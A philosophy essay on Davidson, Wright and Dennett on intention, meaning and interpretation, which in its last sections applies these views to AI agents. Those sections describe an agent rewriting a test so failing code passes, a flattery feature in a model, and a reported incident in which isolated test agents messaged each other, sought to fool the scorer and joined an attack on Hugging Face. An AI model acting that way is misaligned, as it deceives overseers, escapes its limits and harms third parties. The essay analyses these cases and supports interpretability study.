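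"The Emergence of Thought" adds that a cause can be ambiguous in what Davidson calls width. Whenever there is a table in front of the child, there is also a flat surface, a colour and a piece of furniture. Claudine Verheggen, writing in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), calls this the aspect problem and the earlier ambiguity the distance problem. She thinks the distance problem isn't a real problem, since even a creature that has never triangulated can respond to things around it. The aspect problem is harder because any two causes are alike in endless ways, so the speaker has to treat some likenesses as the ones that count. If the speaker has always been alone, whatever seems to her to be the same sort of thing is the same sort of thing, so she can't be mistaken about it.

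If the child calls a stool a table and the teacher says it isn't one, neither can settle the matter just by insisting. The child can then see that a response may seem right and still be wrong. On Verheggen's account, they settle between them what "table" applies to, but after that it isn't up to either of them whether a particular stool is a table.

Animals also triangulate in a simpler way. Each fish in a school reacts almost instantly to the movements of the others. Some monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and the others take the right kind of cover even if they haven't seen the danger. Davidson thinks that thought could not have arisen without interactions like these, and that they already leave room for error. A monkey may give the eagle call when there is no eagle, and the others will expect one but not see it. But we are the ones who describe the call as a mistake.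 To have the concept of an eagle, Davidson argues, a monkey would have to recognise that it and another monkey were responding to the same thing. He thinks two creatures can know this about each other only if they can tell each other what they have in mind.

The requirement looks circular, because creatures apparently need language before they can triangulate in the way that makes language possible. Verheggen accepts the circle, saying that Davidson is giving necessary conditions for meaning and isn't trying to build it out of something simpler. Davidson thinks we have no satisfactory vocabulary for the stages between a mindless creature and a thinking one. A mouse with suitable vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it, and an infant also means nothing by her first words. But adults respond to her sounds as if she were talking, and eventually she does talk.

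### Byrne's unheard word

Byrne calls Davidson's argument a "transcendental deduction of the existence of next-door neighbours". If Byrne understands it correctly, it implies that if nobody ever overhears him say "chair", there is no answer to the question of what he refers to by it. Davidson can't reply that an interpreter *would* have taken Byrne to mean chairs if she had been there. Davidson claims that an actual second creature is necessary, and even a hermit has possible interpreters.

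Verheggen's version of the argument avoids this result. She says that speakers don't have to triangulate on every word, because they can explain some words using others. Their use of words only has to go back, directly or indirectly, to occasions on which they did triangulate. Byrne learned to talk among other people, so he can mean chairs by "chair" even if he says the word only in an empty house.

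This seems right about Byrne, but it makes the argument depend more on another of its parts. If a speaker's existing concepts can determine what a new word is about when she is alone, a partner isn't always necessary to select one cause from many. Davidson must maintain that she needs a partner for her *first* concepts, because she couldn't otherwise have the idea of being wrong. A critic will answer that she can get this idea from the world without anyone's help. Arthur, for example, expected the metal to give way, and it didn't. Verheggen would reply that Arthur could always decide that it wasn't the same sort of thing as the metals he knew, and that nothing would make this decision correct or incorrect. This reply is a reason to accept the fifth step but hardly a proof of it, since Arthur's bigger fire suggests that he didn't feel free to decide whatever he liked.

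### Swampman

Davidson's demand for the right kind of past has a strange consequence, which he describes in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This creature, the Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends in English and write articles about radical interpretation, and nobody notices any difference.

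Davidson says the Swampman can't *recognise* his friends, because it has never met them. It also can't mean "house" by the sound it makes, because it didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Davidson doesn't see how it could mean or think anything at all. On his view, a thought needs the right kind of cause, just as a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it.

Davidson's view of the Swampman is easier to accept about memory than about thought in general. The Swampman can't remember a house it has never seen. But suppose it makes the sounds "I intend to go home" and then goes to that house. A radical interpreter who met it on the way could interpret everything it said and did, and she would succeed completely by her usual standards. If Davidson is right, she would be wrong about all of it. He can say that she wasn't fully informed, because she didn't know about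 the lightning. But he also holds that meaning is publicly observable, and she could study the creature and its surroundings as closely as she liked without discovering that it meant nothing.

The Swampman would also acquire a past of its own. After a few months of talking to people about tables and houses, it would have triangulated as often as many children have. It would then presumably mean something by its words, although it would sound just as it did on its first day.

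Wright's account doesn't settle whether the Swampman can intend anything. The creature seems attentive, and its behaviour fits what it says about itself. But whether it meets the C-conditions also depends on whether it has the concept of intention, and Wright doesn't explain what gives a concept its content.

### If successful prediction is enough

Dennett's intentional stance requires none of this history. If we suppose Malcolm's dog believes the cat is in the oak, we can predict that the dog will stay at the oak and ignore the maple. If we best predict its behaviour by attributing that belief to it, then on Dennett's view it has the belief. Its behaviour may not show whether it thinks of the tree as the oak or as the tree from the last chase, but Dennett can accept that there is no fact of the matter. The Swampman has beliefs from its first step, because we can predict its behaviour just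 as well as Davidson's. Dennett could treat the missile like the thermostat, since too many different sets of beliefs would fit the little that it does.

This fits better with how people ordinarily talk about dogs and babies. But a creature can be predictable without being able to wonder whether it is mistaken, as Ruth did when she asked herself whether she really intended to resign. To do that she needed the concept of intention, and perhaps other people to learn it from. Davidson's argument is more convincing as an account of this ability than of all thought.

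| | Wright | Davidson | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The concept of intention, if the subject's judgement is to settle what it intends | The concepts of belief and objective truth | No particular concept |
| Language | Not among the C-conditions | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Other creatures | Others must be able to make sense of what the subject claims about itself | The subject must have communicated with at least one other | None need exist, if the subject's behaviour is predictable in the right way |
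| Past | No explicit demand | Interaction with others and with shared objects | No demand |
| Rationality | Attention to the question and no self-deception | Beliefs that are largely consistent and largely true | Enough to make the intentional stance predict well |
| Malcolm's dog | May have intentions, but its judgements don't settle them | Has no beliefs or intentions | Has them if attributing them gives the best predictions |
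| Swampman on its first day | Depends on whether it has the concept of intention | Means and intends nothing | Has the same beliefs and intentions as Davidson would have had |

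## Is Davidson's interpreter a judge or a witness?

Davidson holds that nobody can mean anything unless she has at some time talked with someone else, but this leaves open whether the other person decides what she means. An interpreter might be like a judge, whose sound verdict is all there is to what a speaker means, or like a witness, who reports what she already meant. Davidson's readers disagree about which he had in mind. Hossein Khani notes that Davidson refused to call himself a realist or an anti-realist about meaning, and that commentators have since called him both.

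### The reading on which the interpreter decides

Byrne thinks one quotation is enough to show that Davidson was an interpretivist, namely the sentence about what a "fully informed interpreter" could know. William Child bases a similar reading on it. He calls the view interpretationism, and on his definition it holds that we can come to understand what beliefs and desires are by reflecting on how an interpreter would attribute them. Hossein Khani, who rejects this reading, states its strongest form as a counterpart of Wright's provisional equation. With S1 for the subject and S2 for the interpreter, it is:

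Ideal conditions hold → (S1 intends to do X ↔ S2 judges that S1 intends to do X)

This equation also has to pass Wright's tests, so the ideal conditions can't include knowing what S1 intends. Hossein Khani doubts that anyone could state the conditions without breaking that rule, because stating them would require saying what makes an interpreter fully informed.

However, Hossein Khani and Byrne are discussing slightly different claims. Byrne attributes to Davidson only the claim that, a priori, what people think matches what an Ideal Interpreter would judge. This would hold even if the interpreter were just a witness who could never be wrong. Hossein Khani attacks the further claim that the interpreter's judgements at least partly make the facts what they are. Davidson could therefore hold the view Byrne attributes to him and still think of the interpreter as a witness.

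Davidson's famous sentence is compatible with the interpreter being either a judge or a witness. There may be nothing to learn beyond what an interpreter could know because her verdict settles what the speaker means, or because meaning always shows in behaviour. A passage from 1990, which Byrne also quotes, suggests the latter. In it Davidson says that meaning is "entirely determined by observable behaviour", though he adds that it doesn't follow that anyone could define meaning in terms of behaviour. If behaviour determines what Ruth means, the interpreter only has to find it out, but then it isn't obvious that Ruth's own judgement settles anything either.

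### Actual interpretation and interpretability

In his 2023 paper, Hossein Khani argues that people arrive at the third-personal reading by confusing two things Davidson says about interpreters. In discussing triangulation, Davidson asks how a creature comes to have concepts at all, and there he requires *actual* interpretation. But for a competent speaker to mean something by a particular remark, he requires only that she be *interpretable*. If Ruth mutters "I'm leaving" in an empty lift, she means that she is leaving, whether or not anyone works this out.

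Hossein Khani supports the distinction with remarks from across Davidson's later work. In "First Person Authority", Davidson says that "the best the speaker can do is to be interpretable". Ten years later he says that meaning something requires "a practice of one's own, a practice that can be understood by others". He also says that speaker and interpreter must share an understanding of what the speaker means, and Hossein Khani comments that they can do so only if the speaker already means something. In a footnote to "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson describes the hearer as trying to interpret the speaker's words as the speaker intended them, which suggests that the hearer is trying to get something right.

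Hossein Khani finds more evidence in Davidson's reply to Kripke. Davidson thought the answer to the sceptic was fairly simple: the longer we succeed in interpreting someone as speaking a certain language, the more confident we may be that she is speaking it. Kripke's sceptic denies that there is anything to interpret, so this would be a bad answer if the interpreter's judgements were supposed to create the facts. It makes better sense if Davidson took facts about meaning for granted and was asking only how we know them. But a defender of the third-personal reading can also explain the reply, by saying that everyday interpreters may be gathering evidence about what an ideal interpreter would conclude. On either reading, Davidson hasn't told the sceptic what the facts consist in.

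These passages make it hard to believe that Davidson wanted an interpreter to rule on every remark. But they don't establish Hossein Khani's other claim, that the speaker's own judgement settles what she means. Neither Ruth's intention to be understood in a certain way nor her practice of using her words is a judgement about what they mean. According to "Knowing One's Own Mind", her words get their meaning from whatever she regularly applies them to. So what she means may already be settled before an interpreter considers it, without her own judgement having settled it.

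### A "potential object of interpretation"

Hossein Khani uses the interpretability constraint in Wright's *Rails to Infinity* to bring Davidson and Wright together. Wright wants a person's opinions about her own meanings to have authority but still be open to error. He says this requires her to be "an at least potential object of interpretation", whose claims about her meanings can be defeated by how she goes on to use the words.

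Hossein Khani explains why Wright needs this. Suppose nobody could make sense of Ruth. Then nothing could count against her opinion that she means addition by "plus", and whatever seemed right to her would be right. The presumption that she isn't deceiving herself would also be empty, since no evidence could overturn it. Hossein Khani concludes that a first-personal account needs the notion of an interpreter, even if no interpreter ever gives a verdict on Ruth.

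He presents this as a correction of Byrne, whom he quotes as saying that on first-personal accounts the interpreter is "otiose" and could be eliminated. Byrne, however, says this about the reductive theory of belief that he contrasts with interpretivism. On a first-personal account, as Byrne describes it, the subject plays the interpreter's part herself, perhaps with ideal powers of introspection. But the argument from Wright doesn't depend on the misquotation. It shows why a *second* person has to be possible, and Byrne doesn't mention one in his description.

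The constraint leaves speakers much freedom. Ruth could start calling resigning "gardening", and she would mean resigning by it as long as somebody could catch on. According to Hossein Khani, Davidson's version of the constraint follows from his account of intention. To speak is to intend one's words to be understood in a certain way, and nobody can intend what she knows to be impossible. If Ruth knows that her manager can't take "I'm going gardening" as notice, she can't intend him to take it that way, so she isn't giving notice.

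Hossein Khani is right that the two versions are compatible, but Davidson's argument about what Ruth can intend depends on her beliefs about her hearers, while Wright's constraint depends on whether her practice actually makes sense. If Ruth wrongly believed that everyone could follow her private jargon, she could intend them to understand it, but her claims about what she meant might still fail Wright's test.

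### Pure intending

Hossein Khani's other argument comes from a change in Davidson's view of intention. In 1963 Davidson explained intentional action by the desires and beliefs that cause it. On that account, to state someone's intention was just to describe her action in terms of her reasons, not to report a further state of mind. This doesn't work for Ruth on Sunday evening, because she has not yet done anything. In "Intending" (1978) Davidson calls a case like hers *pure intending*, which may occur without any action or reasoning about what to do. He came to think that something like it must be present in every action that takes much time or needs preparation.

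Hossein Khani reports that Davidson then argued that a pure intention is not an action, a belief or a kind of wanting. He proposed instead that it "simply is an all-out judgement" that the action is desirable. An all-out judgement is unqualified. Davidson needs the term because the same action can be desirable in one way and undesirable in another. Eating a particular sweet may be desirable in so far as it tastes good and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. Davidson calls these qualified judgements *prima facie*. If a *prima facie* judgement were enough for an intention, people would constantly intend both to do things and not to do them.

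Ruth might judge that resigning is desirable in so far as it would end the night shifts, and undesirable in so far as it would end her salary. On Davidson's account, she intends to resign only when she judges all-out, without such qualifications, that resigning is desirable. She can make that judgement even while thinking that, all things considered, it would be better to stay, and she is then irrational in the way philosophers call weakness of will. The account also allows for her trip to the dentist, which she can judge desirable without judging it pleasant.

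Since Ruth makes this judgement herself, Hossein Khani takes the account to be first-personal. He writes it like this:

Certain conditions hold → (S intends to do X ↔ S judges that doing X is desirable)

The right side of Wright's equation includes "S judges that she intends to do X". Richard Holton calls a concept an *echo* concept if it appears in the judgements a philosopher uses to explain it. Popularity is not an echo concept if a thing is popular when most people judge that they like it, because they can judge this without having any opinion about whether it is popular. Intention is an echo concept for Wright but apparently not for Davidson.

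Hossein Khani thinks we may rewrite Davidson's equation to match Wright's. His three reasons all start from Davidson's insistence that intention can't be reduced to anything else. The first is that intending and judging desirable are the same thing under two names, so the names are interchangeable, like "water" and "H2O". The second is that it doesn't matter to an all-out judgement which feature of the action attracts Ruth. The third is that if "desirable" stays in the equation, Davidson must explain desirability. Reducing it to something else starts a regress, and if he leaves it unexplained, he might as well have left intention unexplained.

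The first of these reasons doesn't support the change. Davidson identifies intending to do something with *judging* it desirable, not with its *being* desirable. If we use his identity to replace the right-hand side of the equation, we get:

S intends to do X ↔ S intends to do X

This is true, but it contains no judgement by S about her own intentions. To reach Wright's equation, we would have to replace "doing X is desirable" with "S intends to do X" inside the judgement, which Davidson's identity doesn't allow. The other two reasons show at most that Davidson left something unexplained about desirability. However thin that notion is, the judgement that resigning is desirable is about resigning, so it differs from the judgement that Ruth intends to resign, which is about Ruth.

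A person can also make either judgement without the other. In June, Ruth sincerely judged that she intended to resign, but she may not have judged, all-out, that resigning was desirable. If she did not, then on Davidson's account she had no such intention, and she was mistaken about herself even before anyone had evidence of it. Someone packing a suitcase may also have judged it desirable to catch the early train without thinking about her own state of mind.

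For the same reason, "Intending" doesn't provide the account of self-knowledge that Hossein Khani hopes to find there. He says that Ruth has authority because making the all-out judgement is enough. It may be enough for her to *have* the intention, but she could have it without knowing that she does. Davidson's proposal also doesn't explain what makes her judgement about resigning rather than complaining. Davidson could still say that this depends on how an interpreter would understand her, so someone who accepts everything in "Intending" can also accept a third-personal account of content.

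### Two passages that pull in opposite directions

Byrne quotes a claim from Davidson's "The Second Person" (1992) that seems to go against Hossein Khani. Davidson argues that nobody could "satisfy all the conditions for being interpretable" without someone actually interpreting her. Hossein Khani cites the same page for the claim that speaking a language requires only that speakers make themselves interpretable, but on Davidson's view they can't do that without an actual interpreter.

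Hossein Khani can accept this by placing the actual interpretation in the past. He says that once a speaker has learned her first language, she can mean things without anyone continuing to interpret her. This fits Davidson's reasons for the claim, which concern how a child's responses come to be about tables. Even while the child is learning, her teacher helps to fix what she is responding to by responding to tables himself, not by judging what she means.

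But keeping the two questions apart limits what Ruth's own judgement can settle. If other people helped to determine which concepts she has, they also helped to determine the content of her judgement that she means addition by "plus". Her judgement may settle which of her concepts the word expresses, but it can't settle what those concepts are.

The Swampman, Davidson's accidental double, illustrates the difference between actual and possible interpretation. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that the example sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. Both are response-dependent. One ties a word's meaning a priori to responses that a suitable person could have to it, the other to responses that such a person did have. An interpreter could make excellent sense of the Swampman on its first day, but nobody ever has, and Davidson says that it means nothing.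 Hossein Khani would presumably answer that the creature has no concepts yet, so there is nothing to interpret. In that case, being interpretable must involve more than behaving in a way that an interpreter could make sense of.

The other passage, from a 1994 reply to Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, is awkward for Byrne, who calls it "glaringly recalcitrant". As Byrne quotes it, Davidson says he never "argued that every language is radically interpretable". He had argued only that radical interpretation of natural languages *is* possible, not that it must be. Byrne takes him to mean that human languages just happen to be open to a radical interpreter. If that is all Davidson thought, reflection alone can't show that the facts about meaning always match the radical interpreter's conclusions. She might fail to understand a speaker who nevertheless meant something, as a witness might miss part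 of what happened.

Byrne thinks this contradicts Davidson's 1986 argument against scepticism. Davidson reasoned that a radical interpreter has to find most of a speaker's beliefs true by her own standards. If the interpreter knows everything about the world, whatever is true by her standards is true, so most of the speaker's beliefs must be true. The argument would hardly impress a sceptic if it depended on radical interpretation happening to work for human languages. Ludwig describes the principle that would make the argument work, that any speaker is in principle interpretable by any other speaker in any environment. Combined with the principle of charity, it implies that speakers must be mostly right about their surroundings, but he and Lepore prefer a weaker principle.

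It may be possible to soften the contradiction. In the same reply, Davidson denies having argued that a language must be *radically* interpretable to be interpretable at all. Perhaps someone with more information, such as a neighbour who grew up with the speaker, could learn a language that the radical interpreter could not. The "fully informed interpreter" of 1986 might then be someone like this neighbour. But we would have to say what extra information she has, and it could not simply include what the speaker means. Davidson's claim was also interesting because the interpreter seemed not to need any extra information.

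On balance, Davidson's interpreter looks more like a witness than a judge. But the interpreter seems to report how Ruth uses her words among other people, and only sometimes what she thinks she means by them. Hossein Khani has a stronger case against the third-personal reading than for the first-personal one.

### Settling a claim and defeating it

Suppose he is nevertheless right, and both accounts involve a subject who judges and an interpreter who could object. It may then seem that nothing is left to argue about. One way to find the remaining difference is to write the interpretability constraint into the first-personal account. Given Wright's C-conditions, it becomes:

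S intends to do X ↔ S judges that she intends to do X, and an interpreter *could* make sense of S on that basis

The third-personal account, given ideal conditions for the interpreter, is:

S intends to do X ↔ an interpreter *would* judge that S intends to do X

The accounts agree if only one interpretation makes sense of Ruth and it matches what she says about herself. They can disagree when several interpretations make sense. Suppose Ruth judges that she intends to resign, and her conduct is perfectly intelligible if she does, but slightly more intelligible if she is only trying to get a pay rise. If the interpreter's judgement settles the matter, the slightly better interpretation is correct and Ruth is wrong about her own intention. If an interpreter can only defeat Ruth's claim, she intends to resign unless there is definite evidence that she is deceiving herself. Similarly, an appeal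 court that may overturn a verdict only for a clear error will let stand some verdicts it would not have reached itself.

They also differ, as they did over Ruth in June, about what happens when a person's own judgement about what she intends is defeated. Only an interpreter who settles the matter also determines what she intends instead.

A third-personal account can narrow the gap if it requires the interpreter to give special weight to what Ruth says about herself, as in Wright (2012). The more weight her word gets, the less often the interpreter will overrule her for a slightly better interpretation. If it gets enough weight, the two accounts might give the same result for every claim Ruth makes. The only difference would then be the one between Socrates and Euthyphro, over whether the interpreter judges that Ruth has the intention because Ruth has it, or Ruth has it because the interpreter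 would judge so.

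## Artificial systems seen from the interpreter's side

If an interpreter's judgement settles what a subject intends, the subject need not be a person. On this view, a machine has intentions if a suitably placed interpreter would find them in its behaviour, even if it has no opinion about itself. This makes the third-personal account easy to apply to *language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and to the *agents* that companies build from them. An agent is a language model that can also run programs, search the internet or control other software, and works step by step until it finishes its task or uses up its budget.

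### What prediction grants an agent

On Dennett's view, an agent has whatever beliefs and intentions best predict what it will do. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a program that keeps failing an automated test. He expects the agent to look for the fault, change the code and run the test again. He knows nothing about its billions of internal settings, so he predicts this by crediting it with an aim and some information. Such an agent reads files and reacts to error messages, so an interpreter has much less choice about which beliefs and intentions to attribute to it than to Dennett's thermostat.

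*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, recommends everyday psychology as a practical vocabulary for studying language models and reporting the results. This is close to Dennett's 1971 position. On his bolder 1979 view, many present agents really believe and intend things. This doesn't imply that they are conscious, because his condition for belief doesn't include consciousness.

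Suppose the agent can't find the fault and rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes. It may have intended only to make the program pass, or it may have intended to satisfy the programmer and believed that he would look only at the test result. Both interpretations predict what it did. They predict different behaviour if he announces that he will read the code, since an agent that wants to satisfy him should then leave the test alone. Dennett accepts that if no such change in circumstances would ever produce different predictions, there may be no fact about which intention the agent had.

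This is less worrying than it sounds, because interpretations that predict the same behaviour in every possible situation also imply the same answer about whether the agent is safe to rely on. The practical danger comes from interpretations whose predictions match in every situation anyone has tried but differ in others.

Dennett's view also leaves open what the intentions belong to. A company can run thousands of agents from one model, each with its own task. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask about representation mainly in the model, and about action mainly in the chatbot built on it. An interpreter might predict best by treating each run of the model as a separate subject, or sometimes by treating a group of runs as a single subject.

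### Turing's test and what Davidson would add to it

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should exchange typed messages with a human interrogator and try to pass for a human being. Byrne reads the test as a weak form of interpretivism, which he states roughly as follows:

An Ideal Interpreter who had the right information about x would be inclined to judge that x thinks → x thinks

Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Byrne also sees no reason why the machine should have to pass for human, since it would be enough to convince the interrogator that she is talking to something that thinks. Because Turing required the machine to pass for human, he had to answer objections, such as that machines can't fall in love, that would matter to a test for being human but not to a test for thinking.

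Byrne suspects that the appeal of this thesis comes from a bad argument: you are surely a paradigm case of another mind, so there are other minds. Even that argument can't get started with machines, because people don't agree that any machine is a paradigm case. Turing's interrogator is also much worse placed than the Ideal Interpreter, because she sees only text. A machine might convince her and still fail to convince someone who knew more about it.

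Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, objected that the interrogator sees too little to tell whether a computer thinks. A computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and typed answers don't show that it does. When the interrogator reads "It is raining", she assumes that the machine uses the words as English speakers do, which is part of what she was supposed to find out. Kurt's interpreter could connect "Es regnet" with rain because she stood in the rain with him. If she had only received his letters, she could have learned which of his words tend to go together, but not what any of them was about.

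Davidson accepted judging a machine from the outside, but he thought Turing's test hid too much from the interpreter. She must be able to see which things in their shared world cause the machine's responses, and the machine must have a history of dealing with such things and with other people. Adding a camera to the test would therefore not be enough. A newly assembled machine that behaved perfectly would be in the same position as the Swampman on its first day. In "Representation and Interpretation", from the same 1990 volume, Davidson again discussed what an artificial thinker would need. He held that thoughts come only in large, mostly rational patterns, so someone who knew how a machine works would still have to interpret it to know what it thinks.

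Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that passing the Turing test doesn't make a machine a thinker, but rejects Davidson's reason. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that answers every question exactly as a man called John would. Kuczynski accepts that Robo-John can't mean Plato by "Plato", because it has never had any connection with Plato, however indirect, but he denies that it therefore can't think at all. People think when they dream of unicorns, although no unicorn has ever affected them. A brain that had spent its whole existence in a vat could still do mathematics, and it could know what a leg is, because having that concept only requires knowing what legs do. Kuczynski concludes that missing connections with the world rule out some concepts but don't prevent thought.

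The dreamer is a weak example, because she acquired her concepts while awake. The brain in the vat is a better one, but Davidson would deny that it knows what legs do, and Kuczynski mostly relies on it seeming obvious that the brain is intelligent. Kuczynski's objection does show that the point about Plato isn't enough, and that Davidson also needs his general argument that thought requires other people and shared objects.

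Kuczynski also considers the reply that the scientists who built Robo-John knew about Plato and passed that connection on. He avoids it by supposing that a sandstorm assembled the machine. But companies trained today's language models on the writings of people who had seen tables and read Plato, so the models' use of "Plato" does go back to Plato through those people. This may not be enough for a model to mean Plato, because Davidson required dealings with things and people, and reading what others wrote about their own dealings seems to fall short of that.

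### Systems that see and use tools

Many current models take pictures as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that process images and words in one shared internal space, where a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" end up close together. They use this to answer the objection that language models can't represent a world they have never perceived. Image input also helps Davidson's interpreter, who can show the model a cat, then a fox, then a drawing of a cat, and see how it responds to each, much as she watched Kurt in different weather.

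The interpreter has even more to go on when an agent uses tools. An agent and its user can both open the same file, and if the agent has misdescribed its contents, the user can say so and the agent can look again. Files and error messages are unlike tables or rain, but both parties respond to them, and each can respond to the other's mistakes about them. For these objects, Davidson's demand for something shared seems largely met without a robot body.

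The demand for a history is harder to assess. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so a correction lasts only as long as the agent keeps a record of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's related argument that something has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong evidence. They reply that models learn from what they read within a conversation, and that people forget things too. But a child who learns the word "table" still knows it in her next conversation. An agent has the right kind of past only if the model's training counts as part of it, and Davidson's writings don't settle whether it should. Present systems meet his complaint about Turing's narrow evidence much better than they meet his demand for a past.

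### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against existing theories of mind. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, requires more than this for belief. It attributes beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A model could therefore represent a great deal and still have no beliefs, if its behaviour was too disorganised to promote any goal.

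One of their reasons for doubt is that a plain language model only produces text, which at first sight is a poor medium for complex action. They also question whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A model's behaviour in games suggests that it can form the necessary plans, but they call the evidence inconclusive. Agents that work for days with software tools weaken the doubt about action but don't remove the doubt about stability, since an agent may pursue one goal throughout a task and another when someone words the task differently.

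Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue more directly, on Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. This argument has the advantage of starting from what everyone can observe. A critic will reply that a railway timetable also answers questions, in one sense, and that if Cappelen and Dever mean answering as a person does, they have assumed much of what a sceptic disputes. An interpretivist can support them by pointing out that a timetable doesn't ask what you meant, notice that you have missed the last train or suggest a bus. As behaviour becomes richer, it becomes harder to explain without mentioning beliefs.

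Some philosophers compare a language model to a library, whose books mean something because their authors did. The comparison is less convincing when a model makes up a name for something nobody has named, since no author has used that name. An interpretivist can say that the model intends the name to refer to that thing, if this best explains how the model later uses the name. Goldstein and Levinstein warn, though, that whether a model's sentences have meaning is a different question from whether the model has a psychology.

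Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 new problems in mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski argues that relying on behaviour in this way is misguided, because intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers as well as on the answers. Two students may hand in the same correct proof when only one of them understands it. Dennett could reply that further questions would expose the other student. That reply works if a difference in understanding always shows in what a student or system would do, which Grzankowski's side denies.

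### Looking inside: Chalmers's thought log

An interpreter usually can't look inside a person's head, but engineers can record everything that happens in a language model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for using this evidence to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be. Researchers have had some success in finding the concepts that are active in a model, but Chalmers thinks this isn't enough. The concepts of killing and of humans are active both when a system represents "Kill humans" and when it represents "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because believing that a war has started is very different from aiming to start one.

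Chalmers's main challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a second system to keep a running list of an AI system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. A log would therefore have to select the attitudes that matter. Chalmers would also like it to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have.

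Chalmers presents the programme as a successor to radical interpretation. He says Davidson's interpreter has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, whereas Lewis's may use all the physical facts about Karl, including those inside his head. (Strictly, Davidson's interpreter also knows the surroundings and which sentences the subject holds true.) Interpreting a machine is a further variant, which starts from the program's structure, internal settings, activity and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's exercise was imaginary, because nobody has that much information about a person, but Chalmers says it is closer to a real task with a machine.

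The best-known example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activity to correspond to a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the model's moves suited the altered board. The activity therefore carried information about the board and guided the model's moves.

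The Othello researchers could train their probe because they already knew where the pieces were. When the facts are less clear, researchers would first have to establish the truth about whatever the model might be representing. Probes also find states that resemble beliefs, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. Another method breaks a model's activity into millions of features. In one Anthropic model, a feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened that feature, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Another feature was active when the model flattered people. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so this feature may reveal a habit rather than a thought.

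### Does the judge become unnecessary?

Chalmers hopes for a complete theory of the physical conditions under which a system has a given attitude. With that theory and a full record of a machine's workings, one could calculate its beliefs and goals without relying on anyone's judgement to settle them. Defining beliefs by Byrne's inner light bulbs would likewise have made Byrne's interpreter redundant.

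No such theory exists yet. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that most candidates use. On the first, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, and on the second, it represents whatever it helps the system to deal with. The Othello model satisfies both. But the two principles could give different answers about a state that reliably occurs when a user is lying but affects the model's replies only by making them more polite. To decide whether the model then believes that the user is lying, we would have to do what an interpreter does and see which answer makes better sense of everything else the model does. This shows only that we still need interpreters to find out what the model believes, not that their verdicts make the answer true.

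Access to the inside also helps with Byrne's objection about the forgotten rabbit. Engineers can save a model's state, add the hunter and rerun the model as many times as they like, so its interpreter can find out what it would have done. This makes her far more reliable than Byrne's interpreter, though still not infallible a priori.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a large set of cybersecurity tests in which an AI agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They published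 their conclusions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It would also be natural to explain the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. Either motive would lead an agent to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, so the attack alone doesn't show which motive the agents had.

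The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These show that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags days before the attack, so they did not need the attack to get them. Many were also confident that their task could not be solved in the intended way, and they were often right, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they needed to know about the scorer.

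That belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had. An interpreter who credited them only with true beliefs would have found their efforts senseless. Their mistake explains what they did, and they made it because they had read the paper. Dennett and Davidson both say an interpreter should treat error this way.

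It is less clear why so many agents joined in. METR reports that they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the common effort and were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested instead that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. An agent that wants to help and one that follows instructions will behave alike when another agent asks for help, but should behave differently when they see an agent in difficulty and nobody has asked for anything. Investigating this was outside the terms METR had agreed with OpenAI.

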